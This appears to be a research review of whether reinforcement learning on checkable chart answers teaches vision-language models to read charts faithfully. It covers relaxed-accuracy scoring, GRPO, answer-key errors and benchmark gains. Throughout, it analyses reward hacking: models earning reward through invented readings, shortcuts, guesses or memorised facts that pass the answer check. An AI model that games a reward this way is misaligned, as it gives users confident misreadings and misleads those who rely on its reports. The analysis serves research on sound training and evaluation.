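# Do models trained on checkable chart answers learn to read charts faithfully or to mislead?

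## Chart questions, checkable answers and what misleading means

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. In chart question answering, a person gives the model a chart and a question about it, and the model writes an answer. Since about 2025, researchers have trained models for this task by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and those that earn a higher score, called the reward, become more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a stored one, but a match does not show how the model reached its answer. It is therefore an open question whether this training teaches models to read charts faithfully, stating values, scales and comparisons that match the chart, or to give confident misreadings that sound plausible to the people who rely on them.

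### What a chart question asks

*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) is the standard collection of chart questions. The paper opens with a line graph of opinions about Brazil's economy and two sample questions. One asks for the peak value of the orange line (87). The other asks which year has the most divergent opinions (2015). To answer it, a reader has to work out the gap between two lines in every year and find the largest. Both questions have short answers that a program can compare with an answer key.

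The 20,882 charts come from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 of the questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from written summaries of the charts. When Masry and colleagues sorted 300 of the human-written questions by type, about 76% needed at least two operations, such as a sum followed by a comparison. Only 13% could be answered by reading a value off the chart.

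The stored answers are good but not perfect. A second crowdworker answered each human-written question, and the two answers matched exactly in 61% of cases. In a sample of 500, agreement rose to 79% once the researchers allowed for typos and for variants such as "3$" and "3 dollars". They settled the mismatches by hand. They also inspected 1,250 generated questions and found that 87% were complete, answerable and correct. A wrong stored answer makes a test slightly less precise, but in training it also means the model is rewarded for giving that wrong answer.

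For numbers, an exact match would be too strict, so Masry and colleagues took over a rule from an earlier dataset called PlotQA. Under this rule, relaxed accuracy, a numeric answer $p$ counts as correct if it lies within 5% of the stored answer $g$:

$$|p - g| \le 0.05\,|g|$$

A numeric answer passes if it is within 5% of the correct value, and any other answer must match exactly. For the orange line's peak of 87, everything from 82.65 to 91.35 passes. The researchers added the tolerance because question-answering systems at the time first extracted a data table from the chart image, and they did not want to penalize small extraction errors. Many current models read the image directly, but the rule has stayed. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) used it to score numeric answers, and *Chart-FR1* (2026) made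 it part of a training reward, although a tolerance this wide can let real misreadings through.

Such misreadings still occur in the strongest models. *Chartography* (2026) is a set of 100 expert-written tasks about charts that professionals use at work. In one task, a model followed the correct percentile curve but read the length as 101.5 cm, which was 0.5 cm too high. Relaxed accuracy would have counted that answer as correct. Another task used a wind rose, a circular chart of wind speed by direction, and asked which three directions had winds above 8.5 m/s for the longest total time. The answer was south, south-southwest and west. The model gave southwest instead of west, though the chart shows almost no strong wind from the southwest. *Chartography* screened its tasks for difficulty against frontier models, so these cases illustrate the errors that remain but don't show how common they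 are.

### Training on answers that a program can check

An older form of reinforcement learning for language models scores their outputs with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a fixed check and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model responds to a prompt, a function compares the response with the known answer, and the reward is a constant for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The first training set held about 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems and instructions that a program could confirm had been followed. The objective also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting version. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, models that drifted further typically had lower average scores across a wider set of tests.

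Charts suit this method because many questions about them have one definite answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Chart-RL* and restrict their training set to questions with a mathematically deterministic result. The reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect or malformed one. Training questions are also easy to produce. In *ChartM3*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models write code that generates data, draws the chart and computes answers to the harder questions, producing 142,000 question-answer pairs. *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead used 20,000 existing items from ChartQA. Some of these answers are only loosely verifiable. When the answer is a phrase rather than a choice among options, Xu and colleagues ask another language model whether the trained model's answer agrees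 with the key.

A model trained in this way normally writes out its reasoning, called a rationale, before the answer. Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both add a format reward, which is also 1 or 0. An attempt earns 1 if the rationale is inside one pair of tags and the answer is inside another. The reward requires a rationale but does not depend on its content. Xu and colleagues state that their reinforcement learning uses only questions and final answers. The part of the score that depends only on whether the final answer matches the stored one is called the answer reward.

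To turn these ones and zeros into changes in the model, both teams use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

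that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, within a limit on the size of each step.

Zhang and colleagues sample eight attempts per question. If two of the eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven are correct, the wrong attempt gets −2.65 and each correct one only +0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a good reason to select questions by difficulty. Xu and colleagues did so by having small models try each question ten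 times and discarding those that proved too easy.

When the reward comes only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. A sentence in the rationale that misstates the axis therefore gets the same reinforcement as the correct answer that follows it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, says more generally that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives."

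*DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics by sampling many answers to each problem. Training made the majority answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct, so the gain seemed to come from making good answers more frequent rather than from new ability. If the same holds for charts, training will make more common the readings that the model could already produce and that happened to end in the right answer.

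### One set of figures, two charts

Much of what follows uses an example from Lauer and O'Brien (2020), *How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs*, which tested whether common tricks of chart design mislead people. The example is a bar chart showing home sales of 15,509 in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016. The vertical axis starts at 0 in the honest version and at 15,000 in the deceptive one.

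*Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations* (O'Brien, 2017), a master's thesis that uses the same sales figures, prints the exact values on the bars in both versions. Nothing written on the deceptive chart is false, but the heights of its bars are not proportional to the sales. A design feature that pushes readers towards a wrong conclusion is a misleader, and the wrong conclusion it suggests, here that sales soared, is the trap answer. An upside-down axis is another misleader.

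A question that asks for the number of sales in 2016 could go straight into a training set, because it has a definite answer, 16,303. The researchers instead asked people how much sales had increased, on a scale that runs from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot") in the version Tonglet and colleagues reproduce. O'Brien worded the question so that no response would be right or wrong, which leaves a verifier nothing to compare a response with. But the shortened axis distorts this judgement of size. Training sets that admit only questions with a definite answer will tend to leave such judgements out.

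### Misreading, being fooled and misleading

A model can get a chart wrong in several ways. The broadest is misreading, which means getting a value, label or comparison wrong for any reason. A model that wrongly reports 16,803 sales for 2016 has misread the chart, whether or not the axis caused the error. The wind-rose error in *Chartography* also looks like a plain misreading.

A chart's design fools a model only when the misleader causes the error. A model gives the trap answer if it compares the heights of the two bars, ignores that the axis starts at 15,000, and reports that sales multiplied. Researchers can test for this by redrawing the same data with an axis that starts at zero. If the error disappears, the design probably caused it.

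A rationale may also misdescribe the chart even when the answer is correct. For example, a model could copy the printed label but write that the axis starts at 0, that the 2016 bar reaches 16,303, and that the answer is therefore 16,303. This output has reasoning-answer consistency because the rationale and the answer agree, but it is not a faithful reading because the chart's axis starts at 15,000.

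Inspecting a model's answer cannot settle whether a person ends up with a false belief. Someone who glances at the printed label will disregard the figure of 16,803. Conversely, a model can quote both sales figures correctly, call the change a surge, and leave the reader with a false picture of the market. Tonglet and colleagues reasonably warn that models could pass wrong interpretations on to their users and so help spread disinformation, but they tested the models' answers and did not measure what users came to believe.

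Misleading does not require intent. O'Brien counts a chart technique as deceptive whether or not the designer meant to deceive, and lists time pressure, inexperience and a wish to mislead among the causes. Here, a model "learns to mislead" if training makes readers come away with false beliefs more often, whatever goes on inside the model. A model that misleads people often, but less often than it did before training, has not learned to mislead.

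### Right answers from wrong readings

Suppose a training question about the deceptive chart asks which year had more home sales. The stored answer is 2016. A model can arrive at a right or a wrong answer from a right or a wrong reading:

| | Reading matches the chart | Reading does not match the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (2016) | Reads 15,509 and 16,303 and picks the larger. Reward: 1 | Takes the axis to start at 0, infers an enormous rise and picks the taller bar. Reward: 1 |
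| Wrong answer (2015) | Reads both values correctly, then names the wrong year. Reward: 0 | Attaches each bar to the wrong year. Reward: 0 |

The answer reward distinguishes between the rows of this table but not the columns. Another paper called *Chart-RL* (2026) tries to do better with a language-model judge that gives three grades: 1 for a correct answer whose reasoning can logically lead to it, 0.5 for a correct answer without such support, and 0 for any wrong answer, however good the reasoning. But reasoning can logically support an answer without matching the chart. In the top right cell, the supposed enormous rise implies that 2016 had more sales, so a judge applying the criterion as written could give full marks.

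The effect of training depends largely on how often correct answers come from correct readings. If they nearly always do, rewarding correct answers also strengthens faithful reading. If shortcuts such as picking the taller bar succeed often enough, training strengthens them too, and they will fail on a chart with an inverted axis or a question about the size of a change. A wrong reading harms a reader only if it sounds convincing and the reader accepts it without checking. No known study trains a model on chart answers and then measures what the people who rely on it believe, so the evidence has to come from separate experiments on each of these steps.

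## What a reward for the right answer does not check

Suppose a bar chart shows bar A at 62 and bar B at 48. A model misreads the axis scale and halves every value, so it reads the bars as 31 and 24. If the question asks which bar is larger, the model correctly answers A. If it asks for the ratio of A to B, the model correctly answers 1.29, because halving both numbers leaves their ratio unchanged. If it asks for the difference, the model answers 7, but the stored answer is 14. The answer reward penalises the misreading only on this third question.

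Other misreadings still produce correct answers to other questions. The table also includes a model that reads every bar 10 units too high. Numerical answers are scored by relaxed accuracy, which accepts any number within 5% of the stored answer.

| Question | Stored answer | Every value halved (31, 24) | Every value 10 too high (72, 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bar is larger? | A | A: reward 1 | A: reward 1 |
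| How many times as large as B is A? | 1.29 | 1.29: reward 1 | 1.24: reward 1 |
| By what percentage is A larger? | 29.2% | 29.2%: reward 1 | 24.1%: reward 0 |
| What is the difference? | 14 | 7: reward 0 | 14: reward 1 |
| What is the value of A? | 62 | 31: reward 0 | 72: reward 0 |

A model that multiplies every value it reads by the same factor still gets rankings, ratios, percentage changes and shares of a total right. A model that adds the same amount to every value still gets rankings and differences right. Whether an error is caught also depends on the question's wording. "How many times as large" and "by what percentage larger" are about the same fact, but the model that reads 10 units too high passes the first and fails the second. This is because an error of 0.05 is small relative to 1.29, while an error of five percentage points is large relative to 29.2%.

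### A tolerance wider than the change

The home-sales chart showed 15,509 sales in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016. If a model copies the 2015 label and answers 15,509 for 2016, it is off by 794, or 4.9%, so the answer passes, even though 794 is the entire change the chart was drawn to show. A model could also answer 16,284 for 2015 and 15,488 for 2016. Both answers pass, and together they turn a rise of 794 into a fall of 796.

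In general, if two positive values $a$ and $b$ may each be off by 5%, the difference between them may be off by as much as

$$\frac{0.05\,(a+b)}{|a-b|}$$

as a fraction of its true size. For bars of 62 and 48 that is 39%. For the home sales it is 200%. The tolerance is therefore least suitable for charts that compare large numbers with small gaps between them.

A model can also earn the reward after reading the wrong point, if that point's value is close to the correct answer. One training question in Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Chart-RL* asks for the accuracy of the model with the second-highest running time, and the stored answer is 94%. The reward accepts answers whose relative error is within a preset threshold. If that threshold were 5%, any answer from 89.3% to 98.7% would pass, even if it was read from the wrong point.

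The 5% rule is a convention across the field. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ChartQA, PlotQA, ChartBench and half a dozen other datasets and models that use it, and finds that measured accuracy rises as the margin widens to 10% or 15%. *ChartMoE* (2024) reports results under several margins in response to criticism of the rule.

Stricter scoring is feasible when the chart prints its values. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of how well models convert documents into structured data, allows a 1% error on labelled charts and checks every annotated data point. Its predecessor checked about ten values per chart, or 13% of all plotted values. Under a 1% margin, 15,509 would fail as an answer for 2016.

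### Years scored as numbers

A percentage margin makes little sense for a calendar year, but the rule that Masry and colleagues set out for ChartQA contains no exception for years. The answer to their sample question about Brazil's economy is 2015. If the scorer treats years as ordinary numbers, an answer of 1950 would be off by about 3% and would pass, as would any year from 1915 to 2115, a range that probably includes every year on the chart.

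Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in a follow-up benchmark, *ChartQAPro*, which requires an exact match for years, multiple-choice answers and true-or-false answers but keeps the 5% margin for other numbers. A smaller percentage would not solve the problem, because even a 1% margin around 2010 spans 20 years in each direction. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies the 5% formula to ChartQA and to numeric questions from another benchmark, CharXiv, and mentions exact matching of years only for ChartQAPro. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), who created CharXiv, had asked for numeric answers to a stated precision.

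Some training rewards replace the cut-off with a sliding scale. *BIGCHARTS-R1* (Masry, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives a numeric answer a reward of $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is its relative error. Under this formula, an answer of 1950 earns 0.97 when the correct answer is 2010, and an answer of 15,509 earns 0.95 for the 2016 home sales. An answer of zero for the change in sales has a relative error of 1 and still earns 0.5.

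Small gaps between these scores can matter, even though the scores look generous, because GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose four of eight attempts give the exact answer, 16,303, and four answer 15,509. Relaxed accuracy gives all eight a reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from them. The sliding scale gives the exact answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. This difference shrinks if the group also contains a much worse attempt. If four attempts answer 16,303, three answer 15,509 and one gives a word instead of a number, the advantages are about +0.44, +0.30 and −2.64. Training then reinforces the wrong figure about two-thirds as strongly per attempt as the right one.

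### Guesses and answers that need no chart

A model that guesses on a yes/no question will be right half the time. If it guesses on all eight attempts, there is a 99% chance that some guesses are right and some wrong, so training will reinforce whatever reasoning accompanied the correct guesses. With four options the chance is still 90%. Luck averages out over many questions, but a model can still exploit an imbalance in the answer key. If 60% of the stored answers are "yes", always saying yes earns 60% of the reward. Wang and colleagues kept equal numbers of yes and no answers for this reason when they wrote new questions to test chart models. They also point out that two chart benchmarks, FigureQA and ChartBench, score models only on yes/no questions. The reinforcement learning data for BIGCHARTS-R1 includes a sample from FigureQA.

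A model may also get the right answer from memory, without reading the chart. Some of the questions that Masry and colleagues generated for ChartQA were about facts that were not in the chart, such as which province includes Cape Town. The researchers removed questions whose answers did not appear in the chart's data table, but the Cape Town question would pass this filter if the table listed provinces. Charts of well-known statistics carry a similar risk, since a model may have seen the figures in text.

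Several teams have measured how much reinforcement learning achieves without the correct images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain gray canvas. When they tested it with the real images, its accuracy had risen by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 23.8 points for a model trained on the real images. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on gray canvases achieved nearly four fifths of the gain from real images. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that training with blank or randomly swapped images also raised accuracy, sometimes by more than normal training did. They attribute this to the model sometimes inventing the missing visual content and still reaching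 the right answer, which the reward then reinforces. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) likewise reports an average of 56.3% with text only and 55.8% with images.

These experiments mostly used geometry and mathematics problems, whose text often contains much of the needed information. The text of a question about the height of an unlabelled bar contains much less of it. The models in Ye and colleagues' study still needed images at test time, since no version gained more than five points without them. So the training probably improved how the models reasoned and used what they could already see. It did not necessarily improve their visual perception, and could even harm it. When Ye and colleagues trained on real images for 400 steps and let the vision component change too, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but success at locating a named point in pairs of coordinate plots fell from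 45.5% to about 41%.

### One training update

Consider a single chart question and eight attempts at it. Three attempts read the chart faithfully and answer correctly. Two invent a reading and also answer correctly. Three answer incorrectly. The rewards are five ones and three zeros, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.625}{0.484} \approx +0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0-0.625}{0.484} \approx -1.29$$

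Each of the five correct attempts receives +0.77, whether its reading of the chart was faithful or invented. Two of the five had invented readings, and they receive two fifths of the positive reinforcement. They would have received −0.77 if the reward had also penalised false readings.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this in terms of equivalence classes: when a check gives a sound argument and a fabricated one the same score, training has no basis for preferring the sound one. Suppose training removes all the wrong attempts and leaves the balance among the correct ones unchanged. Accuracy rises from 62.5% to 100%, and the share of attempts with faithful readings rises from 37.5% to 60%. But the share that pair a correct answer with an invented reading also rises, from 25% to 40%.

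Training on math problems shows a similar pattern. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for invalid steps in solutions with correct answers, and found them in 20% to 40% of such solutions from three models. As reinforcement learning steadily raised one model's accuracy, the share of its correct answers reached through flawed steps stayed at about 30%. Flawed solutions seemed to help early on, when the model could rarely produce a sound one, and to hold it back later. Treating them as wrong answers slowed the early gains but improved the final result.

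### Why faithful reading may win anyway

The argument for rewarding correct answers is that faithful reading should succeed more often than anything else. A made-up value may happen to fit one question, but it will fail on most others, and training strengthens whatever succeeds most. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO makes a model more likely to pass the answer check than the starting model was. The proof does not show how the model passes it.

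Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, supply the missing step, under a condition. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, $\beta$ the probability that incorrect reasoning does, and $p$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning. For a large group of attempts with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

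$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training makes correct reasoning more common on average, even though the reward never inspects it.

Suppose the three wrong answers among the eight attempts above also came from invented readings. Then all three faithful readings led to the right answer, but only two of the five invented ones did. The average advantage is +0.77 for a faithful reading and −0.46 for an invented one. Training would still reinforce the two lucky attempts, but overall it would discourage inventing readings.

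Suppose instead that the three wrong answers came from faithful readings followed by arithmetic slips. Three of the six faithful readings then led to right answers, as did both invented ones. The average advantage is now −0.26 for a faithful reading and +0.77 for an invented one. The rewards are the same as in the first case, but the update makes faithful reading less likely. This case is plausible when careful reading takes many steps and a shortcut takes one.

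Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail when a model's existing biases happen to produce correct answers. They also say that any trait associated with correct answers becomes more common in the same way, which is how they explain why answers grow longer during training. Their experiments, all in mathematics, broadly support the theory. On two recent sets of competition problems, the trained model was more likely than its starting version to produce at least one solution with a correct answer and correct reasoning, however many attempts it was allowed, up to 1,024. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning also rose throughout training. But on easy questions, a substantial share of answers still contained flawed reasoning when accuracy was already close to 100%.

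That steady rise conflicts with the constant 30% in Ding and colleagues' study. The teams trained different starting models and used different language models to judge the reasoning, and either difference could explain the conflict. In both studies, flawed reasoning remained after most of the wrong answers were gone. Such flaws may be even harder to detect with charts, because a judge that checks only the logic can miss a misread value.

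### Questions that favour faithful reading

Whether $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ depends largely on the training questions. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on every question except a share $w$ that exposes it, and faithful reading succeeds with probability $f$. Faithful reading earns more only if

$$f > 1-w$$

If a model that reads charts faithfully still gets 15% of questions wrong, the shortcut must fail on more than 15% of questions for the reward to favor faithful reading. Even then, a model can learn to use the shortcut where it works and read carefully elsewhere.

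The argument is strong when the questions ask for differences and individual values as well as rankings, and when several questions cover the same chart. The model that halved every value and the one that read 10 units too high each pass three of the five questions in the table above, but only a faithful reading passes all five. Varied axes also help, because picking the taller bar stops earning the reward once enough axes are inverted.

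The argument is weak when most questions ask which value is larger, when the answers are yes or no, or when the charts all look alike. Masry, Puri and colleagues note that ChartQA charts usually print the values on the bars or lines. A model can earn the reward on such charts by copying a label, even if it misreads the axis. Familiar question wording can also create shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues reworded questions from existing chart benchmarks without changing the charts, the accuracy of one model, SPHINX V2, fell by 34.5 percentage points, from 63.2%. That model had seen similar questions in supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but a model rewarded for right answers could learn the same kind of shortcut from repeated question templates.

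Ye and colleagues tested whether better questions are enough. They drew plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming it. They then moved that point sideways, which changed the answer from −1 to 6 but left the question the same. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format. On new plots with 20 points, more crowded than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After the first 30 steps, models trained on gray canvases had gained almost nothing. Adding a caption that contained the answer to each training question shrank the gain by nearly two thirds.

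This study is the best available evidence that rewarding correct answers can teach models to read charts faithfully, since coordinate plots closely resemble scatter charts. It used the usual reward, and its result depended on the questions. However, the plots were simple and synthetic, and none had deceptive axes. Because the study scored answers, it shows that the model learned to find the right point, but not that its written reasoning was accurate, which researchers have to check separately.

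### Errors in the answer key

A faithful reading earns no reward if the stored answer is wrong. Masry and colleagues found faults in about 13% of the generated ChartQA questions they inspected, and they cleaned only the test set. If the same rate holds for the 20,901 generated questions in the training set, about 2,800 are faulty. These generated training questions also make up roughly two thirds of the data used for reinforcement learning in *BIGCHARTS-R1*, which describes its sources as human-labelled and verified.

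Many such errors do little harm under GRPO. If the stored answer is nonsense, all eight attempts will probably miss it, and the correctness reward will have no effect on the model. Errors are more dangerous when a model is likely to reproduce them. On the deceptive home-sales chart, the 2016 bar is about 2.6 times as tall as the 2015 bar, although sales were only 1.05 times as high. Suppose a labelling program measured the bars and stored 2.6 as the ratio. If six attempts faithfully answer 1.05 and two answer 2.6 based on the bar heights, the two wrong attempts each receive an advantage of +1.73 and the six faithful ones each receive −0.58, so training would make the model more likely to give the misleading answer.

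This could happen wherever another model estimates the stored values from a picture. Masry, Puri and colleagues warn that such estimates contain many errors. To avoid the problem, they had a model write code to imitate each chart, drew a new chart from that code, and discarded the original. If the model misread the original, the new chart shows the misread values, so the answer key is still correct for the chart that the trained model sees. In supervised training, the redrawn charts raised average accuracy across several benchmarks from 66.2% to 68.7%.

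Careful annotation can make errors rare. In *ChartGalaxy++* (2026), experts checked the annotations of 1,000 chart images and found that 27 of 21,856 numbers, or about one in 800, were wrong before correction. Neither this audit nor the one for ChartQA sorts the errors by whether they match a trap answer, so the published error rates do not show how often a training set rewards a model for giving the trap answer.

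## What training on chart answers improves

Rewarding models for right answers about charts can also raise their scores on chart collections they did not train on. Three studies found this with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open vision-language models from Alibaba, in versions with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The gains suggest that the models learned more than the quirks of their training questions, although some are smaller than they first appear.

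### Gains from a few hundred hard questions

In *Chart-RL*, researchers at Oracle trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 448 multi-step questions from CharXiv, a collection of charts from scientific papers. They then tested it on two other collections. MultiChartQA has 2,000 questions, many of which require combining information from several charts. ChartInsights has 22,000 questions about operations such as sorting and filtering.

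For comparison, they also trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. One version imitated only the stored answers, and another imitated worked solutions written by GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Imitating answers | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 39.1 | 40.3 |
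| Reinforcement learning, 448 hard questions | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 hard questions | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10 hard questions | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6,200 easy questions | 34.8 | 36.0 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitating bare answers, but its lead over imitating worked solutions is much less certain. The paper's significance tests compare each method with the untrained model, not with the other methods. If the two methods were equally good, a two-point gap on 2,000 questions would arise by chance about one time in five. The 0.3-point gap on ChartInsights is also within sampling error. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to work through a question in steps, which either method can teach. Reinforcement learning is more practical, though, because nobody has to supply the steps.

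Training on ten questions produced about two thirds of the full gain on both tests. Ten charts cannot cover much of chart reading, so this part of the gain probably came from skills the model already had. *DeepSeekMath* reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in mathematics.

The easy questions came from PlotQA and asked for single values, such as the sodium content of one sample. The model soon answered about 90% of them correctly, but its test scores did not improve. GRPO explains part of this, because a question teaches the model nothing when all eight attempts earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of that is

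$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

which is 43% when $p$ is 0.9 but only 17% when $p$ is 0.2, roughly where the hard questions started. The researchers conclude that difficulty matters more than quantity. That may be right, but the two training sets differ in other ways too. PlotQA has only a few chart types and builds its questions from templates, while CharXiv's charts come from real papers.

The paper also reports that accuracy on MathVerse, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams, rose from 1.8% to 2.8%, a 55.6% relative improvement. Scores that low are a poor measure of mathematical ability.

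### The same data drawn differently

A model that reads a chart faithfully should give the same answer however its data is drawn. To test this, the Oracle team used RobustCQA, which redraws charts in many styles. Reinforcement learning averaged 36.4% accuracy across 25 categories, compared with 34.4% for supervised fine-tuning. It did better in 18 categories, tied in five and did worse in two. The largest gains, of six percentage points, came with hatched bars, moved legends, rotated tick labels and one kind of stair plot.

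However, the results for the 25 categories do not include the original model. Fine-tuning the model to imitate answers had lowered its scores on the other two tests, so beating the fine-tuned model does not show that reinforcement learning made the original model more robust. The 18 wins are also not independent, since the categories contain charts redrawn from the same data.

Reinforcement learning scored lower than supervised fine-tuning in two categories, log scales (0.30 against 0.33) and scaling (0.32 against 0.34). Both categories change how a position on the chart translates into a value, while most of the others change colours, layout or type of mark. On an ordinary axis from 1 to 1,000, a point halfway up is worth about 500, but on a logarithmic axis with the same ends it is worth about 32. A model that assumes even spacing would overestimate that point by a factor of about 16. Truncated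 and inverted axes also change the link between position and value, so a real weakness here could make a model easier to mislead.

The differences are too small to establish such a weakness. RobustCQA has 400 charts, and each category appears to contain a redrawn version of all of them. On that assumption, the losses amount to 12 questions and 8 questions. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about

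$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.33 \times 0.67}{400}} \approx 0.033$$

which is larger than either loss. Even if reinforcement learning had a true advantage of two points in every category, chance could easily turn a few of the 25 results negative. These two results are a good reason to run a larger test on altered axes, but little more.

### Larger training sets

In BIGCHARTS-R1, Masry and colleagues first trained models to imitate reasoning written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, then used reinforcement learning on 32,297 questions, with the sliding reward for numerical answers. The smaller model's average across several benchmarks rose from 59.2% to 68.7% after imitation and to 72.1% after reinforcement learning. The larger model's average rose from 69.5% to 71.7% and then to 74.5%.

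Most of these benchmarks come from the same collections as the reinforcement learning questions. CharXiv is the exception, and the gains there were smaller. On its reasoning questions, the smaller model improved from 32.6% to 37.4% over the two stages. The larger model started at 41.3%, fell to 39.4% after imitation, and returned to 41.3% after reinforcement learning.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Xu and colleagues found that the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on ChartQA when it answered directly, but only 74.8% when they asked it to reason first. The BIGCHARTS-R1 baseline, also measured with reasoning first, is similarly low at 75.1%. The final score of 88.2% is 13 points above that baseline but only about four points above the direct-answer score, although the two teams scored answers slightly differently. Much of the gain on ChartQA therefore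 seems to be a recovery of the accuracy that the untrained model lost when it reasoned first.

Masry and colleagues also tested generalization more cleanly by training the smaller model on ChartQA alone. Reinforcement learning and imitation gave similar results on new ChartQA questions, but reinforcement learning did much better on PlotQA and DVQA. This is encouraging because charts in those two collections often have no printed values, so a model that had only learned to copy labels would have gained little. But imitation can make a model worse on unfamiliar charts, so part of the difference may be due to harm from imitation rather than improvement from reinforcement learning.

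Xu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training on the same 30,000 questions from ChartM3. On ChartM3's test questions, imitation raised accuracy from 45.0% to 58.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 52.4%. Reinforcement learning did better on other collections. On ChartQA, it raised the score from 83.9% to 85.3%, while imitation lowered it to 82.2%. On CharXiv, reinforcement learning raised the score by five points, while imitation hardly raised it.

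Xu and colleagues needed far more than ten training questions. With 5,000, their model's score on ReachQA, another chart benchmark, fell below its starting point. Moving to 30,000 questions raised that score by about seven points. They attribute the early drop to reinforcement learning being unstable on small samples.

### Does training improve simple reading?

CharXiv is useful here because it tests simple reading separately from reasoning. Its validation set has 1,000 charts, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists four descriptive questions and one reasoning question for each. The descriptive questions mostly ask for information visible on the chart. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning.

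| Model | Descriptive questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChartM3, 3 billion parameters | 59.6 → 65.4 | 33.2 → 34.9 |
| BIGCHARTS-R1, 3 billion | 62.9 → 62.4 | 36.0 → 37.4 |
| BIGCHARTS-R1, 7 billion | 69.0 → 66.6 | 39.4 → 41.3 |

Masry and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly helps with reasoning and does little for simple retrieval. Their larger model lost 2.4 points on descriptive questions. The drop is probably real, since it is a little over twice the standard error if the test used all 4,000 questions. Xu and colleagues also say reinforcement learning helps most with reasoning, but on CharXiv their own model improved much more on the descriptive questions than on the reasoning questions.

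The BIGCHARTS-R1 models may have had less left to gain because they had already learned from a very large set of reading questions before reinforcement learning began. The ChartM3 model started without that stage, and its training data covered 62 chart types. Neither team tested this explanation. So far, the evidence that answer rewards improve reasoning about charts is more consistent than the evidence that they improve chart reading.

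### Where the errors arise

To answer a question about a chart, a model has to perceive the marks, turn their positions into values, and calculate with those values. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, tried to find out which step fails. They drew 768 simple scatter plots, each with up to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions, and tested three open models (LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3). All three models always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had 16.

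The researchers then examined the models' internal activity with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a fact from that activity. Probes on the vision encoder, the part that processes the image, recovered the points' positions with 100% accuracy. Probes on the language model, the part that writes the answer, did worse, and in LLaVA-OneVision their accuracy fell sharply. The researchers concluded that the main problem was in passing information from the vision encoder to the language model. But they acknowledged that a probe can pick up information the model doesn't use.

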